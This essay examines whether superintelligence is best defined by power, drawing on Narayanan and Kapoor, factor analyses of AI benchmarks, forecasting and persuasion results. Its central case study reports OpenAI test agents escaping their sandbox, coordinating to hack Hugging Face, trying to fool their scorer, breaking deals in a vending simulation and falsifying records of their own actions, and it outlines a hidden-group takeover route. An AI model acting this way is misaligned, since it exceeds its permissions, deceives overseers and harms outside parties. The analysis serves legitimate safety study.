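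The ability to overpower humanity is also a disposition, because an AI could have it for years without using it. That ability would depend on facts about the AI, the people who would resist it, and what each side controlled. A definition by power is therefore not empty, and can be as legitimate as a definition of "fragile".

But biologists who accepted this answer still had to say exactly what fitness was. Suppose we call one organism fitter than another if it will probably have more offspring. Then a bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed counts as fitter, even if it loses them all. The definition also fails when the number of offspring varies. Imagine two kinds of organism that live for a year. One always has two offspring, while the other has one in odd years and three in even years. Both have two on average, but over two years the steady kind multiplies by four and the variable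 kind by only three.

The philosopher Robert Brandon dealt with this by subtracting something for variation, but how much to subtract depends on the case. Such corrections may be endless, because every good strategy for reproducing leads competitors to develop a counter-strategy. Pence and Ramsey have since proposed a formula based on the long-run growth of all the lines of descent an organism could have.

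A definition by power has the same difficulty, because people would also respond to an AI with counter-strategies. If AI gets better at breaking into computer networks, for example, people will try to protect those networks better. So no fixed list of abilities guarantees that an AI could overpower humanity.

The evidence is also much worse than in biology. Biologists can count the offspring of thousands of similar animals, and a manufacturer can test how fragile its glasses are by smashing a few, but nobody can run repeated tests of an AI's power against whole civilizations. Treating power as a disposition answers the charge that the definition is empty, but evaluators would still have to measure the causes of that power and show that together they would be enough to produce it.

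### The argument without the word

We can check whether a definition is being used in place of evidence by making the argument without the defined word. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, breaks the case for worrying about AI into separate claims before looking for flaws in it. One claim is that any given superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed. Grace's reasons include that goal-directed behavior is economically valuable and that training may produce it unintentionally. We can rewrite the three-line argument the same way, adding the claims it would need to show that a takeover attempt is coming.

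| Claim | Does it need evidence? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI companies are trying to build AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. | Yes, but the companies' stated aims and spending may be enough. |
| 2. They will succeed. | Yes, about how fast AI is improving and whether its remaining weaknesses will last. |
| 3. Such an AI could gain lasting control over humanity if it tried, in the circumstances it would be in. | Yes, about what the AI could do against people who resisted it. |
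| 4. So the companies will build AI that could gain lasting control over humanity. | No, it follows from claims 2 and 3. |
| 5. At least one such AI will try to take control, on its own account or for somebody else. | Yes, about the goals of the AI and of the people who direct it. |
| 6. So an AI that could gain lasting control over humanity will try to do it. | No, it follows from claims 4 and 5. |

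The original version left claims 2 and 3 implicit in the words "building superintelligence". A new record on a mathematics test is evidence for claim 2, but by itself it is little evidence for or against claim 3. "Cognitive tasks" must also mean the same thing in both claims, or Fodor's objection applies again.

The critics can now say more precisely where they disagree. Hanson expects machines to eventually become better than people at nearly all mental tasks, so he could accept claim 2 if it has no deadline. But he doubts that one small project's machine could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks, which is one way claim 3 might come true. Vinding expects machines to keep overtaking people one task at a time, and believes that thinking well is only part of what it takes to get things done.

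Karnofsky's argument reaches claim 4 without claims 2 and 3. His several hundred million AI copies would be no better than people at cognitive tasks. The argument needs evidence that the copies could cooperate and that there would be enough of them to win, but it doesn't need AI to be far superior to us.

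## Whether power belongs to the AI or to its situation

Whether an AI could gain lasting control over humanity depends partly on its circumstances, such as what it is connected to and who is guarding it. In two 2025 essays, *AI as Normal Technology* and *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these circumstances matter so much that we should not treat power as a property of an AI at all. *AI as Normal Technology* says the "slippery concepts of 'intelligence' and 'superintelligence'" have muddled people's reasoning about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor replace them with capability and power.

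### What people can withhold

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published on their blog AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. They argue that capability belongs to the AI system, while power depends on how people design the system's environment. For example, an AI that drafts excellent contracts has that capability whether or not anyone uses the drafts, but it can commit a law firm's client to a deal only if somebody has authorized it to sign.

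Narayanan and Kapoor find capability and power mixed together in a well-known description of "powerful AI", the term that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses instead of AGI. The description lists capabilities such as proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch. Testers could check all of these on the system alone. But Amodei also lists taking actions on the internet, giving directions to people, ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor count these as power because they depend on what people allow. For example, an AI may know which chemicals an experiment needs but be unable to buy them without an account at a supplier.

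This reading is mostly right, although some items belong on both lists. Giving directions to people requires both access, meaning a way to reach them, and capability, meaning the skill to write directions they will follow. Describing access and capability together can be reasonable, since any description of AI at work has to mention what it is allowed to use. But it would be a mistake to see a model prove a theorem and conclude that "powerful AI" has arrived, with everything else on Amodei's list.

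Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can feasibly stay in control of AI, however capable it becomes, by choosing to keep it as a tool and not letting it operate without oversight. They expect businesses to want oversight for their own reasons, as has happened with self-driving cars, and they want regulation where those reasons are too weak. In a later guide to their view on their blog, AI as Normal Technology, they write that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

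Capability is less self-contained than they suggest, as one of their own examples shows. They imagine a more competent successor to o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could search the web and run code. Language models of that time were mediocre at chess, but this system would be superhuman at it by downloading and running a chess program. Without internet access, it would be mediocre again, although nothing inside it had changed. Any report of what a model can do therefore depends on which tools the tester let it use. Power depends on the surroundings even more than capability does. Playing superhuman chess takes one download, whereas controlling a port takes the cooperation of many people and machines.

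### Impact, internals and behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor use the same distinction to explain why nobody can agree on a definition of AGI. People care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world, but they try to define it by properties of the system, and those effects also depend on many other things. The essay sorts definitions into three kinds and finds a serious flaw in each.

The main example of a definition based on impact is in OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor like that AI meeting this definition would unquestionably matter. But they argue that the definition describes the state of the world rather than a system, so testing for it in a laboratory would be "a category error". Part of a medical researcher's job, for example, is to run large experiments on people. If society never lets an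 AI do that on its own, no AI can fully do the job, however capable it is. No one can simulate the working world well enough to find out in advance, either. We would have to wait until AI had spread through the economy, which they expect to take decades.

Other definitions depend on how a system works internally, such as whether it understands causes, plans, and picks up new skills as people do. Researchers cannot easily observe any of this, so they test behavior instead. The most famous such test is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Developers keep building systems that pass these tests without the humanlike internals the tests were meant to detect. AI is also much better at some tasks than others, so it could transform the world long before it resembles a person in every respect, and a definition that required full resemblance would apply too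 late for anyone interested in AI's effects.

Most definitions are based on behavior in controlled settings, which in practice means benchmark scores. But developers can train systems to beat a benchmark without making them useful.

The essay concludes that people can decide only in retrospect whether a system was AGI, because its effects are still undetermined on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists could not doubt that they had succeeded, because the atomic bomb exploded and its use had immediate consequences. The later guide, however, says we may not know whether someone has built AGI even after the fact, partly because the concept is so imprecise.

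A definition of superintelligence by power is closest to the first kind, because it concerns what an AI could do to the world. Nobody can test for it in isolation either. But the argument about decades of slow adoption does not apply to it. A hospital that wants to use AI has to buy products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, while a criminal using AI to break into the hospital's network has to do none of that. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in a May 2026 essay on government intervention that attackers can do harm without going through the slow process of adoption. In their view, the risk of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how resilient society is. The same should apply to an AI that attacks on its own account, since it would not need anyone to adopt it either.

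### One model in two settings

Suppose a company finishes training a model and never changes it again. In the first setting, the model runs on an isolated computer and has no money, email or accounts. Staff check everything it writes before anyone acts on it, and banks, power companies and armies defend their networks well. In the second setting, a customer gives the same model a bank account, an email address and rented servers, and leaves it running unsupervised for months. The networks it can reach are undefended.

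The model would get the same score on a written exam in both settings. Its score under Legg and Hutter's formula would also be the same, because the formula depends only on the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Under a definition by power, the model is clearly not a superintelligence in the first setting, but it may be one in the second if it is capable enough.

If power depends on the situation, a model could become a superintelligence overnight because a customer opened a bank account for it or a government cut its network security budget. It could stop being one when somebody changed the passwords. These consequences are strange, but plenty of useful words depend on circumstances in the same way. Rabbits are invasive in Australia and native to Spain, and "invasive" is still a meaningful word even though the rabbits are the same. We just have to specify a place when we ask whether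 they are invasive.

Whether an AI is "overwhelming" or "takeover-capable" likewise depends on people's countermeasures as well as on the AI. One commenter in the online discussion of those terms pointed out that intelligence and access can substitute for each other. An AI that controlled only a trivial piece of hardware would have to be extremely intelligent to become independent of people, whereas one that already ran a factory could do so with much less intelligence.

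The two settings differ in access and in defenses, and different people are responsible for each. Whoever runs the model decides what accounts it gets, but cannot make a power company on another continent protect its network. Limits on access are also hard to guarantee once a model leaves the company that made it. If the company lets anyone download the model, other people may run it in settings unlike the company's own isolated computer. An official deciding whether to allow a release would need to consider the most permissive setting the model is likely to end up in.

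### Access that nobody granted

So far the model has had only the access that people gave it. But a capable system may obtain access that nobody granted, by finding a password, exploiting a software flaw, earning money or persuading someone to help. If it can, the model in the first setting may be able to move itself into a setting more like the second. Its capability would then partly shape the environment on which its power depends.

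In the first of their two essays, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to worries about AI that seeks power, deceives people or is superhumanly persuasive. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI will have trouble persuading people to release it from confinement, but it might still escape by hacking. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their work, calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

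### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is a good test of the two positions. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that was responsible for most of what followed. It ran them as agents, meaning copies of a model with tools for acting on a computer. OpenAI says it had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. Each agent was supposed to have no access to the internet or to the other agents. This intended setup is close to the first setting in the example. But the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

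OpenAI invited in METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had begun looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were accidentally impossible. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they joined in even though they recognized that this was outside their task.

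The agents gained a good deal that nobody had given them:

- They could communicate with each other, and together they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.
- They reached the public internet, where they found login credentials that people had left exposed.
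- They ran their own code on part of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained administrator-level control over one group of its machines, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI.
- They learned to falsify some of the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR's team examined contained such falsifications, all of them small.

By July 13, when the period under investigation ended, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer and no way to erase the older records that they thought would give them away. They had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours of first making contact. But they believed that the scorer would check how they got those answers, and hundreds of them broke into a company to learn about this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

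Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, but agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in the software it shipped, though Dubach cautions that this does not prove the agents were unable to make one. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data and products were unaffected. METR's team did not investigate what the agents did after July 13 or the full extent of the damage. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the team had to leave much of it to AI agents that were often unreliable.

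The defenders were only partly alert. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face caught the intrusion, in which agents had taken tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI did worse. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27 during an earlier round of the same tests, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service. It shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

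Narayanan and Kapoor can find support in nearly every step of the incident. The agents all shared a service that let them leave messages, the credentials were publicly available, the safeguards were off, and people had dismissed an alarm. Dubach similarly argues that tools, permissions, monitoring and time all shaped what the models could do. The same agents on a machine with no connections could not have reached Hugging Face, and one reader of a later post about the incident asked why OpenAI had not used one. Part of the reason is that the agents needed to install software to do their work, so OpenAI had given them a controlled way to get it. An AI with no connections is safer but has far fewer uses.

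The incident still counts against the claim that power depends on how people design the environment. OpenAI had designed an environment without internet access, and the agents got internet access anyway. Their power depended on the environment OpenAI had actually built, including flaws that nobody knew about until the agents found them. People can choose to deny an AI power only if they can enforce the choice, and how hard that is depends on how capable the AI is. OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to contain its agents, but these did not prevent the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor might fairly answer that their argument about business incentives concerns products in use, not experiments with the safeguards off. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe.

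The distinction between capability and power remains useful, but an evaluator who lists only the access an AI has been given will underestimate its power. The evaluator also needs to ask what further access the AI could gain, how many copies of it could work together, and how soon anyone would notice.

None of this brings the agents near the threshold in a definition by power. They held part of one company's systems for about three days, which is far from lasting control over humanity. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is nevertheless alarmed. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra judges that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident seems more than halfway to a complete AI takeover. This is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress toward a takeover. A reader replied with a list of ways a takeover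 might happen, such as a robot coup or the release of a biological weapon, and thought most would not be possible within six months.

Cotra describes a slower route, in which agents first set up a hidden presence inside an AI company. Cotra thinks they will probably be able to do this within six months. They would then draw newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI until the hidden group controlled the development of future models, and governments and armies might come to depend on those models too. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra thinks they easily could have. The early steps rely on access that nobody granted, while the later ones rely on people handing over work and authority, which Narayanan and Kapoor say we can decline to do. But people would have to know about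 the hidden group to decline in time.

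## Whether AI ability is general

The slow takeover that Cotra fears would require skill at many things, including hacking, hiding from people, winning their trust and keeping to a plan for months. Most of the impressive results in AI are in mathematics and programming. Anyone who treats those results as a sign of danger assumes that they reflect one broad ability, and that this ability would also help an AI gain power. Critics object that nobody has shown either assumption to be true, and they can do so while accepting all the test scores.

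The article in Persuasion makes a modest version of the argument that passing a test doesn't prove wider ability. Lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a machine that passes the exam, largely by recalling the law, may still be unfit to practice. The gap between proving a theorem and controlling a government is much larger than the gap between passing a law exam and practicing law.

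There is strong evidence that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But this pattern could exist without a single ability causing it, and even if AI remained far worse than people at many tasks.

### What a common factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even ones that looked quite different. He proposed that all the tests draw on a single general intelligence, *g*. Researchers use factor analysis to look for hidden quantities like this, called factors, that would explain why scores go together. A common factor is one that contributes to every test, and if it is strong, a single number for each person can predict most of the differences between people's scores.

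Researchers express a factor's strength as a percentage of the variance, which measures how much scores differ from one test-taker to another. This percentage depends on the correlations between tests. A correlation of 0 means that scores on one test do not help to predict scores on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise in perfect step. In the simplest case, where every pair among *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, one number per test-taker can account for at most this share of the variance:

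$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

For twelve unrelated tests, the share is one twelfth, or about 8%. It rises to 54% if the correlations are 0.5, and to 82% if they are 0.8. (Strictly, the formula gives the share of the "first principal component", a close relative of the common factor that many AI studies report instead.)

Tests of people usually give a figure between 40% and 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Krakauer separates this statistical pattern from the idea that one mental capacity causes it. Some psychologists have long accepted the pattern but rejected that explanation. One such view is that each test draws on many small mental processes, and scores correlate because different tests use some of the same ones. For example, a history exam and a written physics exam both require reading, so good readers tend to do better on both.

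### One factor in most studies

To apply the method to AI, researchers treat models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 models on 27 tasks. But in another, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found one very strong factor among 591 models. They suggested calling it achievement rather than intelligence, because it seemed to reflect accumulated knowledge more than the ability to reason about new problems.

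Those models are now obsolete, but studies of newer ones have also found a dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found one across 156 models and ten standard benchmarks, and Krakauer found one across five. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found one in creative work, including storytelling. The most careful analysis is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Zhu set out hypotheses and pass marks before looking at the data, and reported the two hypotheses that failed.

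| Study | Models | Tests | Variance that one number accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The methods differ, so small differences between these percentages mean little. All of them are above the usual range for people.

Zhu used a public leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026, when 96 entries had results on all twelve benchmarks. Some models had several entries, each under different settings. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and multi-step jobs with software tools. If this work needed a separate ability, these four should have formed their own factor, but they did not under the rule Zhu had set in advance. They correlated with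 the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other.

Zhu also tried to predict each work benchmark from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the differences between models, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small improvement suggests that a single score doesn't fully describe a model's ability, although the improvement disappeared under some statistical methods.

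These results are evidence that scores on academic tests carry some information about performance on other tasks. They are weaker evidence about actual jobs, because even the work-related results come from benchmarks. Two models that roughly tied on Epoch AI's index were 17 points apart on the organization's own work.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu mentions another 2026 study that used a more generous rule and found eight factors among 60 models. When *AGC-Bench* controlled for models' general capability, a single factor still accounted for 77% of the variance in creativity. If one general ability explained everything, the creative tasks should have had little in common after that control. Creativity may be partly a separate ability, though still a broad one.

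### How scores can rise together

One explanation for the common factor is model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Developers usually train larger models on more text of every kind, so a larger model may be better at many things for many separate reasons.

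Suppose that practicing mathematics doesn't improve a model's negotiation, or vice versa. A company trains three models on equal amounts of mathematics and negotiation, and then a fourth that specializes in mathematics.

| Model | Mathematics training | Negotiation training | Mathematics score | Negotiation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 unit | 1 unit | 30 | 35 |
| Medium | 2 units | 2 units | 60 | 55 |
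| Large | 3 units | 3 units | 90 | 95 |
| Specialist | 3 units | 1 unit | 90 | 35 |

Among the first three models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.98, and one number accounts for 99% of the variance. A researcher who saw only those scores might conclude that a single ability lies behind both skills, although in this example none does. Adding the specialist lowers the correlation to 0.49 and the share of variance explained to 75%. The specialist's mathematics score is a misleading guide to how well it negotiates.

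Something like this may have happened in 2024, when companies began releasing models that specialize in step-by-step reasoning. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one number accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The later group has just four models, too few to confirm a change.

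Researchers can try to remove the effect of model size statistically. Kearns did this for one leaderboard, and Zhu reports that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The main factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error included the possibility of no fall.

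Much of the factor seems to remain after these adjustments, but this does not prove that there is one underlying ability, because two models of the same size can still differ in how much good training data of every kind they received. The adjustments could also remove too much. If newer models have more of some general ability, adjusting for date would remove part of its effect.

A developer could test whether AI ability is general by giving one copy of a model extra training in mathematics alone, leaving another copy unchanged, and comparing how well they negotiate. The result would be more convincing than any leaderboard, because companies change many things between one model and the next, and a leaderboard cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

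The reason AI abilities rise together matters for predicting what AI will be able to do. If companies keep adding more of every kind of training, a model's abilities will probably keep rising together, whether or not a single ability lies behind them. But if companies concentrate on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, rising scores in those subjects will be less useful for predicting the model's other abilities.

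### Above people at one task, below them at another

A common factor is also compatible with jaggedness. Before the analysis, Zhu rescaled every benchmark so that the average model scored zero. This is standard practice, but it removes any comparison with people. Models could rank in the same order at mathematics and shopkeeping even if the best model beat every mathematician but lost to most shopkeepers.

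Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns. They found a common factor in standard benchmarks, and they also adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven people who had to rely on memory scored 96% on an easy version with pictures and 88% on a hard one. Several AI models scored close to zero on the hard version, although the researchers gave them a complete record of their moves. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 63% with pictures alone and 99% with pictures and a text description.

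People found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened, whereas the models struggled to use a record that was in front of them. Most of the gap came from the pictures. On the text versions, the best models did at least as well as people. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may no longer have this weakness.

Video games are another example. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of one forecaster's predictions, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 first beat Pokémon Red in May, in about 112,000 steps. Many children finish the game, yet AI was already doing original mathematics by the time Claude beat it.

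An AI can be superintelligent under Bostrom's definition even if its abilities are jagged. It might be a thousand times better than people at one task and only twice as good at another, and still be ahead of them at everything. The unevenness protects people only while some of the AI's abilities remain below theirs, and models have passed people at one task after another.

### Schwitzgebel against a single line

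In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that all intelligent beings can be ranked on a single scale, from narrow AI, through people and AGI, to superintelligence. They point out that predictions of an "intelligence explosion" sometimes depend on such a scale. A graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs a vertical axis, and they doubt there is anything for that axis to measure.

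They argue partly that "human level" is a poor landmark. It shifts as machines improve. For example, people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. It is also vague. Somebody could list every kind of mental task, weight each one, and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally reasonable list would give a very different number. And it favors the tasks that people are good at. We cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads or talk to dolphins by echolocation, yet we don't conclude that we lack general intelligence.

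Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper argument starts from a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, in which intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Intelligence is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But there are vastly many of both, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no way to weigh them against one another without being arbitrary. Legg and Hutter proposed weights based on simplicity, but these change with the choice of programming language, which somewhat supports the objection.

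Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning one whose strengths and weaknesses do not follow the human pattern. They expect even very capable systems to make mistakes that few people would make, just as people fall for optical illusions that might look ridiculous to another kind of mind. An odd mistake is therefore poor evidence that a system is stupid. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score is poor evidence that a system is broadly capable, because skill at IQ puzzles may go along with wider abilities in people but need not in AI.

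They also think that AI with great strengths and some lasting gaps is much more likely than AI that beats people at virtually everything. This prediction about technology doesn't follow from their point about measurement. Even if nobody can place two minds on a single scale, one could still be better at every task anyone cares about.

### Alexander's comparison with strength

Scott Alexander had already answered the general argument in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He argues that intelligence can be a useful concept without being a single thing, because most concepts are just "bundles of useful correlations". When we say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother, we mean that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping things, and so on. These abilities go together so reliably that using one word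 for them saves a lot of time.

Words like "stronger" and "smarter" fail in close cases. Tyson might beat the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing but lose to him at lifting weights, in which case neither is simply the stronger man. We can't say whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven, but we can say he was smarter than a toddler. Alexander says we should give up the word "strength" if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or winning fights. But grip strength in one hand correlates with grip strength in the other at 0.76, and math and verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72.

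An intelligence explosion doesn't require a mysterious substance either. Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Anyone who opens it can become even stronger. Similarly, an AI good enough at designing chips could help make the computers that run a better AI. Alexander offers this analogy only to show that the idea makes sense, not that it will happen.

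The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Alexander does not claim that every pair of minds can be ranked exactly, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak. The dispute therefore depends largely on how strong those correlations are. Correlations between AI benchmarks are at least as strong as those in Alexander's examples, but they are inflated because leaderboards include both weak and strong models. Testing toddlers alongside adults would similarly make nearly all human abilities seem correlated.

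Alexander's comparison works best when one side is far ahead, as with Tyson and the grandmother. An AI that proves famous conjectures but loses money running a shop is harder to rank against a person, and we can't predict much from the word "smarter" about which of them would win a struggle for power. Alexander expects that AI will eventually be ahead in enough ways that the gap will resemble the one between people and chimpanzees. "Smarter" would then be useful again, but the correlations don't show that AI will get that far ahead.

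*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) says that researchers read the same evidence differently depending on whether they believe intelligence is one universal capacity or many separate ones. When larger models improve at many tasks, the first group sees progress toward superintelligence, while the second sees improvement on particular benchmarks. The first group worries most about superintelligence, and the second about different dangers in different fields. But even someone in the second group can ask whether the particular abilities that help an AI gain power are improving, and researchers have tested several of these abilities.

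### Forecasting events

To gain power, an AI would need to predict how people and governments would respond to it. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares AI systems with professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so the systems cannot have memorized the answers.

*FutureEval Spring Results* describes the forecasting contest held from January to May 2026. It had 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. Metaculus repeated the comparison in the summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score against the professionals in each contest, where zero is a tie.

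| Contest | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the ten best bots.

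Other forecasting contests show similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. De Neufville wrote a year ago that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). On August 20, a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville has been working with an AI forecasting company, but the Cup's standings are public.

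Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. It argues that an AI that relies on market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market overreacts to news, whereas superforecasters can hold steady. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the concern is reasonable. An AI that copies a market relies on its traders' judgment, and no market would offer prices on the AI's own secret plans. Good Judgment also cites the large margins by which Metaculus's professionals used to win, but these had almost vanished by 2026.

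The forecasting results are probably the best evidence that progress in AI extends beyond mathematics and code. But they measure only how well contestants predict events, not whether they can make an event happen while other people try to prevent it.

### Persuading people

Bostrom's list of skills for gaining control includes social manipulation, and experiments on persuasion measure something close to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), written partly by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI was more persuasive than the experts.

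The experts then practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at key moments. They still lost unless the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, in which case they could tie with it. Its advantage therefore came mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. The advantage is still real, since nobody outside an experiment would have to slow the AI down.

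*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an earlier experiment, begun in August 2025, in which some people watched a video of a human advocate arguing for immigration and others discussed a political issue with a chatbot. The chatbots moved opinions by 0.203 points on the researchers' scale and the videos by 0.135. But the videos lasted a minute at most, while in a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words and could answer objections, so the comparison does not separate the persuader's skill from the advantages of a conversation.

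Changing an opinion in a survey is easier than changing what somebody does, so the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is especially useful. In it, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. It does not refute the prediction, because many people are glad to have given to charity, so giving may not have been against their interests. Convincing a guard to release an AI, or an officer to betray the army, would be much harder. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that most of the research concerns public policy and studies people in the United States and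 Britain. It also cites a finding that the facts in a model's messages mattered more to persuasion than the model's size. If so, persuasiveness may not rise as steadily as test scores when companies build larger models.

Power also requires people who will keep cooperating, and Patel considers their cooperation its main source. A single conversation with a stranger does not test whether an AI could hold a group together for years.

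### Running a business for a year

Andon Labs, the company behind the fifteen online businesses that all lost money, also built a simulation, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes. A model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating by itself, and some suppliers try to cheat it. Its score is the average of five attempts. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that each model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, and that sales depend on price, weather and time of year.

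The *Vending-Bench* simulation directly tests whether AI ability is general. In a talk about it, Petersson (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs, asked whether the excitement about AI's coding carries over to other work. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer on the other benchmarks Petersson listed, so a model has many more chances to lose track of the task.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version of the simulation in which three models ran competing machines on the same busy street and could email one another under false names. The models began to coordinate their prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Although the stakes were imaginary, making and breaking a deal is closer to a struggle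 for power than solving mathematics problems is.

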